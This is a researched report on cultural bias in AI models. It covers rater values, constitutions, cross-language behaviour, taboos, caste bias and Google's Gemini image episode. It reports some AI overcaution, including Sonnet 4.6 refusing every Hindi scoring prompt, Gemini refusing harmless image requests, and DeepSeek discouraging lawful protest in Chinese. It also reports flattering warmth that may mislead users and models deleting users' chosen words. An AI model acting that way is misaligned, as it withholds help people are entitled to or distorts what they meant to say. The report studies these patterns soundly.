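The raters whose judgements guide preference training may mostly come from one culture. Recruiting raters from other cultures would help only if people's ratings reflect their values.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that people's ratings of models' answers may often not reflect their values. They examined conversations about values and controversial subjects from PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated models' answers and explained their preferences. Only 11.4 percent of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 percent factual accuracy. Even when two answers differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4 percent of people gave values as a reason.

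These figures probably understate the role of values, since people may call an answer helpful because it fits their outlook. A language model also sorted the explanations and may have missed subtle ones. Still, a developer who hires raters in 20 countries and records only which answer they prefer may mostly learn which answers are clear and useful. Some preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, which Sahu and colleagues examined, use ratings from AI models instead of people.

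Yao and colleagues suggest asking people directly. More than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore chose realistic situations, ranked the values that mattered in each one, and wrote the answer they would want. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first was concerned with accuracy and the second with public order. Recording only their preferences would have hidden this difference.

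General questionnaires were a poor substitute. Participants' answers to a standard values survey were only 53 percent accurate, barely better than chance, at predicting which of two values they would put first in a situation. This is another reason to doubt that moving a model on the values map will improve its advice.

It also matters who takes part within a country. Demographic groups in the same culture differed by an average of 0.306 on the team's scale, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Models that role-played community members were closer to adults under 45 than to older people, and closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what participants believed themselves. Using such models in place of human raters could repeat the mistake of the 1972 landlords, who misjudged their peers.

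### Written principles

Developers can also write down the values they want. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model revises its answers according to a list of principles, and an AI judge uses the list to choose between answers. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as a set of short rules taken from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules from DeepMind. The current version relies more on broad values and good judgement, and its primary author is the philosopher Amanda Askell.

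The earlier rules did address culture. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) reproduces one that requires choosing the answer least likely to offend people from a less industrialised, less rich or less capitalist culture. But a model can't work out what to recommend just from knowing that it should avoid offence.

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 55 World Values Survey questions chosen because countries disagree about them. Claude's answers were most similar to Germany's (a correlation of 0.86), followed by those of the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States ranked 14th of 89 countries in similarity. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of national averages. As with GPT-4o, this is partly because the study compares one model's uniform answers with averages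 of many people's answers.

Pourdavood also turned each question into a request for advice. One came from a father whose son had just come out to him as gay and whose own parents wanted him to say this was wrong. Adding "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries changed the tone of the advice more than its substance. The position implied by the advice stayed the same in 75 percent of comparisons. When it changed, it moved towards the country's survey results 60 percent of the time. Only 3.5 percent of all answers left the matter to the user's own values or cultural context.

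Jeripity Venkata found that stating a country made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice more group-minded. The choice of topics may explain why Pourdavood's results differ. Pourdavood chose the most divisive topics, including abortion and women's rights, and Claude was firmest on gender and family, where 80 percent of its answers recommended a clear course of action. A model could hold its position on those subjects and still adapt its advice on others, such as paying a cousin's fees.

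Pourdavood attributes the pattern to the constitution. A rule to choose the "least discriminatory" answer has no natural stopping point, so a model that applies it consistently will reach the end of the scale. This is plausible, but the study did not compare Claude with a version trained without the constitution. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B also rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, and neither was trained on Anthropic's rules. Pretraining or training on ordinary ratings could therefore produce the same result. Claude Sonnet 4 also predates the current constitution.

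Wider participation might change the principles. Pourdavood describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed to a constitution. A model trained on it showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' own version. Nobody from another country took part, so the experiment can't show what a more international group would have written.

### Knowledge that comes out better in English

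A model may also have learned about a culture but express that knowledge badly in the local language. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, asked GPT-4o to describe everyday life in China, Egypt, Japan, Indonesia and England as chains of events, such as what people do before, during and after breakfast. The model wrote the chains in English and in each country's language, and two native speakers per country judged them. The table shows the percentage of positive judgements for every country except England, which had only an English version.

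| Country | Specific to the culture, English | Specific, local language | Correct, English | Correct, local language | Coherent, English | Coherent, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80.8 | 59.1 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Egypt | 56.9 | 13.4 | 89.2 | 82.8 | 96.1 | 89.9 |
| Japan | 72.7 | 55.9 | 88.3 | 83.4 | 42.9 | 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 40.0 | 42.1 | 81.0 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 73.9 |

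*AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), published by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work, concludes that English often produced more coherent chains. That is true for China and Egypt, but the chains for Japan were much more coherent in Japanese, and those for Indonesia were slightly more coherent in Indonesian. Averaged over the four countries, coherence was slightly higher in the local languages (71.9 percent) than in English (70.4 percent). English had a clearer advantage in correctness, and its largest advantage was in how specific the chains were to the culture. These results are suggestive at best, because they come from one older model and two judges per country.

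Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, reach a different conclusion from multiple-choice questions in 13 languages. They reasoned that a model may do worse in Arabic simply because its Arabic is weaker, even if Arabic gives it better access to what it has learned about Arab culture. To separate the two, they gave about 80 models both cultural and general questions in English and the local language. They estimated each model's ability θ from the difficulty b of the questions it answered:

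probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

They then subtracted the language gap on general questions from the gap on cultural ones:

knowledge advantage = (θ local − θ English, cultural questions) − (θ local − θ English, general questions)

On average, models built outside the United Arab Emirates did 0.12 worse in Arabic than in English on the cultural questions, but about 0.77 worse on the general ones. Correcting for the general gap gives Arabic a knowledge advantage of 0.65. The local language had such an advantage in 98 percent of model-language combinations. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most of the cultural questions better in the local language even without this correction.

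Translation may have biased the comparison. The cultural questions came from local sources and the team translated them into English, whereas the general questions were originally written in English. If translation makes questions harder, it would lower English scores on the cultural questions and local-language scores on the general ones, and both effects would look like a knowledge advantage for the other language. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, which reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

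The two studies also used different tasks. Picking the right answer from a list requires less fluency than writing a chain of events, so GPT-4o could have recognised an Egyptian custom in Arabic and still described it better in English.

### Whether locally built models solve the problem

If the causes lie in training, a country could build its own model. Tan and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT and ErnieBot supports this idea, since each model largely reflected the culture of its training data. Tan and colleagues also found that people whose cultural background matched the model's produced more useful solutions to local tasks, though not more original ones. The match had no such benefit for global tasks. A field study based on reports from supervisors and their staff found the same pattern.

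Results from India are much less encouraging. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian users, including Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, with six global ones, including GPT-4o. One test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. Other tests covered the values map, cultural facts and etiquette, such as whether a dinner guest may eat with her left hand. The Indian models were no closer to Indian values and practices than the global ones. An average American's answers were a better guide to Indian values than those of any Indian model.

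The same team had 115 Indian participants write about subjects such as a favourite festival while an Indian or a global model offered suggestions. Both kinds introduced writing that was Westernised or made Indian life sound exotic. The tests of facts and etiquette had only 46 and 29 questions about India, but the writing study is consistent with their results.

Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of Indian material, especially in pretraining. Developers made some of the Indian models by training global models further on Indian languages, which sometimes reduced their cultural alignment. Such training can make a model fluent without changing its assumptions much. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) likewise treats fluency and cultural alignment as separate abilities.

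Zhang and colleagues' findings partly fit this explanation. Models that Chinese, Emirati and French developers had pretrained themselves had a larger knowledge advantage in their home language than other models did. Global models adapted to Greek or Polish also had a larger advantage than general models, but those adapted to Persian or Arabic had a slightly smaller one. The Arabic model was a later version of AceGPT, which had failed to get a position on the values map. However, this measure compares each model with its own performance in English, so it can't show that a Chinese model knows more about China than GPT-5.4 does.

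Pretraining a model in a culture's home region does not guarantee that it will represent that culture accurately either. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B misjudged how important God is to Chinese respondents. Yao and colleagues found that regional models playing members of four Asian cultures matched the full group of participants less closely than small random samples of real people did.

The best model also depends on the language. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on average, but another model did better in 36 of 91 languages. A hospital or school choosing a model would learn more from testing several with its own users than from an overall ranking or the developer's nationality.

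## How behaviour changes with the language of a conversation

A model can answer the same question differently depending on the language it is asked in. Two teams, Lu and colleagues and Sun and Wang, disagreed about how often this happens with psychological tests in English and Chinese, and neither studied ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, measures how the company's chatbot behaved in ordinary conversations with real users in 20 languages.

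### From thousands of values to four axes

In this study, a value is anything a reply seems to treat as important, such as encouragement, accuracy or harm reduction. This definition is looser than Schwartz's and includes manners as well as morals. Anthropic had already found 3,307 such values in earlier conversations. Its researchers grouped them by hand into 339 groups, then sampled 309,815 anonymised conversations in which someone had given Claude a subjective task (one with no single right answer). The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The sample was split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language.

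Claude labelled every conversation, marking each of the 339 values as present or absent in the replies and recording the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. The researchers then reduced these labels to a smaller set of axes by finding values that tend to appear together, much as Tao and colleagues had reduced ten survey answers to two scores. Warm replies are often encouraging and positive, and less often rigorous and accurate. One axis therefore runs from warmth to rigour, and a conversation's position on it depends on which group of values Claude expressed more.

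The other three axes are deference versus caution (accommodating what someone wants or guarding against harm), depth versus brevity (explaining fully or doing only what the user asked), and candour versus execution (admitting uncertainty or delivering a polished, confident result).

The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's own values because raw averages would have been misleading. If Hindi speakers more often wanted comfort after a bad day and Russian speakers more often wanted criticism of an essay, Claude would look warmer in Hindi even if it treated both groups identically. The table shows which languages were at the ends of each axis after these controls.

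| Axis | Strongest lean to the first end | Strongest lean to the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, used more humour and affirmed people's ideas more often. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Languages differed most on the first two axes in the table and least on the other two, so Claude's deference in Arabic and caution in English are among the smaller effects.

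The two Arabic results on those steadier axes also overlap, because accommodation and respect for preferences are among the strongest values at both the deferential end and the brief end. If Claude only became more accommodating to Arabic speakers, its scores on both axes would move.

### One business plan, two impressions

Anthropic illustrates the warmth axis with a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who each ask Claude, in their own language, to assess the same business plan, and who may come away with different ideas of how good it is. Suppose the plan is for a café that breaks even only if every table is full from the first month. In Russian, Claude might begin by asking where that assumption comes from. In Hindi, it might praise the concept and the menu, then suggest another look at the early sales figures. Claude mentions the weak point in both languages, but the Hindi speaker may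 be more willing to sign a lease.

The example is hypothetical, and the effect could also be the opposite. If Hindi speakers expect praise before criticism, they may discount the praise and take the gentle suggestion as a serious warning. A reply in the Russian style might then convince them that the plan was hopeless, so Claude would have to word its feedback differently for each person to give both the same impression. Anthropic did not measure how the replies affected users, though it proposes asking them about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions.

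It also matters how large the difference is. The text of the report puts numbers on the differences between models, but it ranks the languages without stating how far apart they are. The largest gap between models is on the deference-caution axis, where Opus 4.7 leans 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 leans 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If each model's conversations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one is

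Φ(0.38 ÷ √2) ≈ 0.61

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. If Hindi and Russian were equally far apart on warmth, the Hindi reply would be the warmer one in about 61 of 100 random pairs. One user would hardly notice that in one conversation, but users have remarked that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, so people can apparently pick up on gaps of this size over time. A study this big can also detect gaps that nobody would notice. With about 15,500 conversations per language, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations would probably be statistically reliable.

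### What the four axes miss

The four axes capture 15 percent of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls, so the four scores summarise only a small part of how Claude's replies differ. The share that language explains is a separate figure and could be much smaller. If the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable, any four axes would capture about 4 ÷ 339, or 1.2 percent, so the researchers did find real patterns. But the other 85 percent may contain differences between languages that these axes don't capture. As The Decoder points out, the ends of two axes also aren't true opposites. A conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candour and execution.

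A more serious difficulty is that the labels may be biased by language. Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them. If it mistook ordinary Hindi courtesy for warmth, the study would report a feature of Hindi as a difference in Claude's behaviour. Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, since a reliable labeller should find the same values in every version, but could not rule out some remaining bias. Translation can also add or remove courtesy, so even a perfect labeller might not give identical results.

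The study covers only the 20 most common languages on the platform, so it provides little evidence about languages with far less training text, where Claude's behaviour could differ more.

### The same opinions in six languages

Anthropic's axes mostly describe how Claude talks to people. A model could be warmer in Hindi than in Russian and still take the same position on every moral question. Kelsey Piper tested models' positions on such questions in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), an article for the online magazine The Argument. Piper wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, some as survey items and some as requests for advice, and paid human translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp then answered each question three times in each language, including English, giving 810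 answers.

Most of the answers were very similar across languages. In one question, a woman asked whether it was her fault that her husband had hit her during an argument. The models told her in every language that it wasn't, and consistently suggested a hotline or support organisation. In another, a parent said "I don't believe in that" about their son being gay. ChatGPT urged the parent in every language to reconsider and keep an open mind.

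The models were also more liberal than most people who speak these languages. When they took a position, they typically agreed strongly that people who dress or identify as the opposite sex deserve the same treatment as anyone else, whereas only 12 percent of World Values Survey respondents strongly agreed.

Answers to more open questions varied more. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT chose good manners, independence and hard work in Chinese, and tolerance, independence and perseverance in English. DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first when asked in Chinese, so Chinese culture may not explain why ChatGPT chose good manners. Piper concludes that people are too quick to find cultural explanations for what is often random variation. The experiment collected only three answers per question, too few to reliably distinguish cultural effects from random variation.

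One exception was more consistent, and involved a user who wanted to join a protest against new labour laws but whose sister thought it was dangerous. DeepSeek helped the user reassure her in both English and Chinese, but in Chinese it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going, and suggested lawful petitions or contacting representatives. When asked in Chinese, ChatGPT gave advice on protesting without this reluctance, so the language alone can't be the cause. DeepSeek's developer may have deliberately trained it to be careful about politics in Chinese, in which case the difference wouldn't reflect a conversational norm.

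Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in English in the chat window and then translated its answer, which may help explain why answers were generally uniform across languages. This can't explain everything, because GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers. Models may also process a question in a form shared across languages before putting the answer into words.

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude's replies to the same prompts in six languages and found that they seldom mentioned local rituals or institutions, or used local ways of building an argument. They read like translations of English templates. Replies differed most from the English ones in storytelling and emotional support, where Claude had more room to use a language's own vocabulary and style. French replies also had about 30 percent more words than German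 ones, but this is weak evidence of a difference in behaviour because many German compound nouns are single words where the French equivalents are several.

### Larger shifts on a finer scale

A March 2026 test of newer models showed clearer differences in opinion. The experimenter asked two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) to score topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society". The prompts were in four languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and each model scored each topic 20 times per language.

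Prompts in Arabic generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised those for religion, Islam and Christianity. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were fairly stable. The spread between languages averaged 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. Larger models may vary more with language, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

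The shifts didn't always follow the opinions of a language's speakers. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, although public opinion in China is not especially accepting. Sonnet 4.6 gave almost every topic a score between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

Piper's results and these agree more than they seem to. Both show little variation on gender equality. On homosexuality, the two sets of results come from different measures. A model whose score falls from 80 to 70 might still give a parent the same supportive advice, so a shift that shows up on a 100-point scale could easily be missed with Piper's questions. But the scale combines importance with approval, and a person can think religion very important to society without thinking it good. A model might also read "society" in an Arabic prompt as Arab society and describe what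 people there value. Its score could then change because it understood the question differently, while its own advice might stay the same.

In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), matched questions also produced different preferences and reasons depending on the language. The paper found a direction in a model's activations for each of 12 Chinese social values, such as friendliness and the rule of law, and used these directions to classify new text with an average accuracy of 84 percent. Researchers could use such directions to check whether changing the language changes how strongly a model represents a value, or only what it writes.

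When AI systems give advice, their tone may change more easily than the substance. Pourdavood found this when users named their country, and Anthropic's and Piper's results together suggest something similar when the language changes. A change of tone can still matter a great deal to someone deciding, for example, whether to sign a lease.

### Adaptation or accident

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences between languages or how many are desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or its training may have worked better in languages with more text. hilaryan, a product manager who builds multilingual AI products, expects both are true (*One Model, Many Personalities*, 2026). Some of the warmth in Hindi and deference in Arabic may reflect how people talk, while some is almost certainly a by-product of the text developers happened to collect.

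Neither the amount of training data nor cultural adaptation neatly explains the results. Claude is most cautious, rigorous and thorough in English, as one would expect if its training worked best in the language with the most data. But Anthropic also trains Claude to be honest about its limits, and Claude was most open about them in Dutch, which has much less text. The Dutch reputation for directness doesn't explain this well, because the candour in question was Claude's readiness to admit its own errors, while challenging the user counted as rigour. Claude's rigour in English is also hard to explain as adaptation, since American managers often soften criticism with praise.

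If a Hindi speaker writes warmly and Claude replies in kind, it is adapting to that person, and controlling for users' values should remove much of this effect. The remaining tendency appears even when users express similar values, so it looks more like a default attached to the language than a response to the individual, although the labels can't capture every courtesy that Claude might be returning. Sonnet 4.6's refusals in Hindi are easier to judge. They were probably an accident of training, because the other models answered the same prompts and no norm of Hindi conversation would explain the refusals.

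To judge whether Claude's greater warmth in Hindi than in Russian is adaptation or an accident, researchers would have to compare Claude with people who speak those languages. They could ask experienced business advisers in India and Russia to review the same plans, each in their own language. If the Indian advisers were warmer than the Russian ones by about as much as Claude is, that would support adaptation. If both groups were equally blunt, Claude's warmth in Hindi would look like an accident. Tracing the difference to the training data would not answer the question, because models also learn conversational norms from data.

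Researchers should also test what readers understand. They could have Hindi and Russian speakers read Claude's feedback in their own languages, then estimate the café's chance of surviving its first year. Similar estimates would mean that the difference in tone had not distorted the message. If the Hindi speakers were much more optimistic, the warmth would be misleading them, even if it was idiomatic. Asking readers which reply they prefer wouldn't be enough, because people may prefer flattery.

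Norms also vary within a language. A Hindi speaker probably expects more warmth from a friend than from a loan officer. If Claude has learned Hindi norms, its warmth should vary with the setting, whereas an accident of training might make it warmer in every setting. Anthropic could check this with data it already has, since it labelled the task and topic of every conversation.

Finally, studies need to vary language and culture separately. *LLMs and Cultural Values*, by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, tested how the prompt's language and an explicit cultural framing affected ten models' answers to 63 survey questions in 11 languages. A similar experiment with requests for feedback could show whether someone in Delhi who writes in English gets the warmth Claude shows in Hindi. If Claude responds only to the language, the niece might get more cautious and critical advice just because she writes in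 English, although her uncle and her family's rules are the same in any language.

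## Cultural failures in deployed products

Experiments on models can show where their cultural knowledge fails, but not how often people encounter failures in finished products. Evidence about that comes mostly from incidents, audits and surveys. A single incident shows that a failure is possible. An audit, in which researchers send a system prepared prompts, can give a failure rate, but only for prompts like those. A survey covers everyday use, but people can report only the failures they noticed and remember.

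### Foreign advice in fluent Indonesian

An Indonesian man asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply was fluent and suitably polite, but it told him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly, and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. He found this odd and mentioned it to a friend, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin, who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years. In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, Barkin (2026) argues that the advice came from American assumptions and that Indonesian families tend to care more about consensus and harmony.

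This was one conversation, and Barkin's article doesn't include the man's exact question or the version of ChatGPT he used. If the man had written that a relative was stealing from him, cutting contact might be reasonable advice in Jakarta too. The article mentions no response from OpenAI.

For a study in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*, Barkin also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions in English and Indonesian. Their answers about education (*pendidikan* in Indonesian) centred on personal development, critical thinking and jobs in both languages, and largely left out the ethical discipline that scholars describe as central to Indonesian schooling.

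The clearest example is *malu*, often translated as "shame". Someone might feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, and the feeling reflects an awareness of their position among other people. When Barkin asked for a definition, the models included this social side. When a question only used the word in a scenario, all three treated it as a private emotion, and one reply suggested self-reflection and building confidence. The models could define the word but didn't apply the definition, much as they had identified a user's country in CAPRI and then chosen the wrong units.

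Barkin calls the pattern "epistemological persistence", meaning that a model's output reflects the same outlook whatever language it writes in. The examples fit that description but don't show how often the pattern occurs. Some may also be old, since the University of Puget Sound, where Barkin works, says the research began shortly after ChatGPT's release. However, research on Persian manners shows that changing the language sometimes does change a model's behavior.

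### Ritual politeness taken literally

Taarof is an Iranian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may tell a passenger, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian would insist on paying, while a foreigner might say thank you and get out. *We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 role-plays of such exchanges, with the model playing one of the characters. Most of the scenes called for taarof. In the others it would have been out of place, for example when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and would feel slighted if the chief executive declined it.

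GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected behaviour, and its verdicts matched human verdicts in 94 percent of the 50 cases checked. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people. The table shows the percentage of suitable replies.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers of Persian | 60.0 | 87.3 |
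| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| The five models | 34–42 | 76–93 |

The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did about as well as people with no Iranian background at meeting Iranian expectations of politeness. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met Iranian expectations. A company that tested its product with such a classifier would miss the problem.

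Translating the prompts into Persian helped every model. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent, and GPT-4o gained 33.1 points. Deleting "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models, so the prompt's language seems to have affected them much more than the country's name did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's outlook stays fixed across languages. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text, gained the least, at 11.0 points. In English, it did no better than the ordinary Llama 3, which is consistent with the Indian evidence that training on a language doesn't reliably teach a model the culture.

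Training on taarof itself worked better. Example answers improved Llama 3's results by 21.8 percent and preference training improved them by 42.3 percent.

These results come from a laboratory, with models that are now old and only 11 people in each human group. Branco and colleagues also point out that taarof is a very specific kind of interaction. Few people trade ritual refusals with a chatbot, so a failure in real use is more likely when someone pastes in a host's invitation and asks how to answer it.

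### Taboos inside everyday requests

Someone who doesn't know about a taboo can't ask about it, so a helpful assistant has to notice the problem unprompted. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) tests this for ten countries. People in Türkiye, for instance, consider it disrespectful to throw away bread, and one set of scenarios buries a plan to do so in a longer request about something else. The paper also mentions chrysanthemums, which signify death in France, and red ink, which is a bad choice for name tags in South Korea.

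Native speakers selected 20 taboos or legal pitfalls per country and five scenarios for each, for a total of 1,000 scenarios. For comparison, the researchers gave the ten models 200 short messages that contained little more than the problematic plan. The table shows how often the models noticed the problem in each format. Its last column, from a separate part of the benchmark, shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to prompts designed to misuse them.

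| Model | Noticed in a short message (%) | Noticed in a longer request (%) | Unsafe answers to attempted misuse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 | 76.1 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4 | 68.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9 | 64.4 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.9 | 60.4 | 18.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.3 | 42.8 | 59.2 |
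| Grok 4.20 | 83.9 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.8 | 13.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8 | 11.5 | 92.0 |

On average, the models noticed 83.2 percent of the problems in short messages and 49.9 percent in longer requests. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 were almost equal on the short messages, but Grok missed three quarters of the problems hidden in the longer requests. A buyer who tested both models only by asking directly about taboos would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

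The models did best on American scenarios (69.5 percent) and worst on Indian ones (37.7 percent), though each country had its own set of taboos, and some sets may have been harder. Taboos about gifts and symbols were the hardest category (31.5 percent), and legal pitfalls were the easiest (56.3 percent), perhaps because laws are written down. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for nine of the countries. The best of them, South Korea's EXAONE, detected 30 percent, and most detected less than 15 percent.

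These figures don't estimate how often models fail users, because native speakers chose the scenarios partly for their difficulty. Every scenario also contained a problem, so a model that attached cultural warnings to everything would have scored very well, even if users found it annoying.

Choi and colleagues conclude that resistance to misuse and cultural awareness "do not always go together". Across all ten models they did, with a correlation of −0.74 between unsafe answers and noticing hidden taboos. Among the seven models whose developers keep the weights private, the correlation was −0.27 and not statistically significant. But with seven models a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to reach significance, so the analysis could easily have missed a real link. Comparisons between individual models are better evidence for the conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most taboos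 but gave unsafe answers to 43.4 percent of the misuse attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed fewer and gave unsafe answers to only 2.8 percent. Developers therefore can't infer from a good safety record that a product will handle a funeral or a gift well, and Choi and colleagues reasonably want them to report the two separately.

### Caste in names and biographies

Other failures concern groups within a country. Caste, a hereditary hierarchy with roots in the Indian subcontinent, places Brahmins at the top and has long exposed Dalits to discrimination and violence. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin" when researchers asked who is clever.

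The Center's article also describes an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office or the head of a research lab, all three gave surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma, and none gave a Dalit surname. All three also gave a name when asked for someone who does manual scavenging, the removal of human waste by hand, which India has outlawed. Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki"; Valmiki is a surname historically tied to communities forced into that work. None refused or warned that the prompt described a discriminatory practice.

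The answers about low-status work are less uniform than the article's conclusion suggests. For cleaning sewage, Gemini and Grok both offered Rajesh Kumar, which the article itself calls generic, and on manual scavenging only Grok made an explicit link to caste. The absence of Dalit engineers is also weak evidence without many repetitions. Suppose one Indian in six had a surname that people recognise as Dalit. If three models each answered the two prompts once and picked surnames in proportion to the population, the chance of seeing no Dalit surname would be

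(5 ÷ 6)⁶ ≈ 0.33

An unbiased system would therefore produce the same result a third of the time. The article gives examples instead of rates, so its evidence doesn't rule out an unbiased system. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues note that most research on such bias has relied on single responses and focused on identities, like race and gender, that matter most in richer countries. They audited caste and religion in GPT-4 Turbo more systematically.

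The Center's audit also found that models sometimes removed the word "Dalit" from text they edited. When an email began with "My name is Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher", Gemini kept the surname but dropped "Dalit" in its more professional version. Claude deleted the word from one person's biography but kept it in another's, and Grok was more likely to preserve it. Many Dalits use the word as a political identity, so removing it changes what the writer chose to say. ChatGPT did the same when it dropped the African American birdwatcher from Jones's joke. A filter that made models avoid the subject of caste could reduce the offensive sentence completions but make these deletions more common.

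Gemini also wrote stories about two successful entrepreneurs. Sunita Kamble, whose surname suggests a Dalit background, founded a sustainable packaging company that created opportunities for marginalised women. Meena Sharma founded a health technology company with venture capital and appeared on "30 Under 30" lists. Two stories can't establish a pattern, and these differ in first name as well as surname. The Center recommends changing only the surname, and researchers could repeat that test hundreds of times.

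The article quotes no response from the developers. It criticises them for relying on filters and content moderation to handle caste, and says India has no binding requirement to test AI systems for caste bias.

### Google's withdrawal of Gemini's images of people

Attempts to avoid stereotypes can also go wrong. In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini app. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), users were soon angry about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about an apparent refusal to show white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) apologised on Google's behalf and acknowledged that some images were inaccurate or offensive.

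Google senior vice president Raghavan gave two causes, quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned the system to show a wide range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

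A varied group of people suits a request for pictures of doctors, but not one for German soldiers in 1943. Google had corrected one narrow default with a rule that ignored context, which made the system less flexible when history determined who should appear.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that the responses were "completely unacceptable" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024). He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. That August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return, at first for paying users and in English.

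The pictures that users shared don't show how often requests went wrong. This failure drew a fuller response from its developer than any other described here, probably in part because it was so visible. Anyone could see that a picture of a Black Nazi soldier was wrong, but an English-speaking reviewer might find nothing strange in a translated answer about family boundaries.

### Indian writers and American suggestions

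Some failures are too gradual for users to notice. Autocomplete tools suggest the next few words as a person types, and browsers such as Chrome and Edge now offer them by default. Users can't instruct these tools to write for a particular culture, so cultural prompting is not an option. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested how these suggestions affect people's writing.

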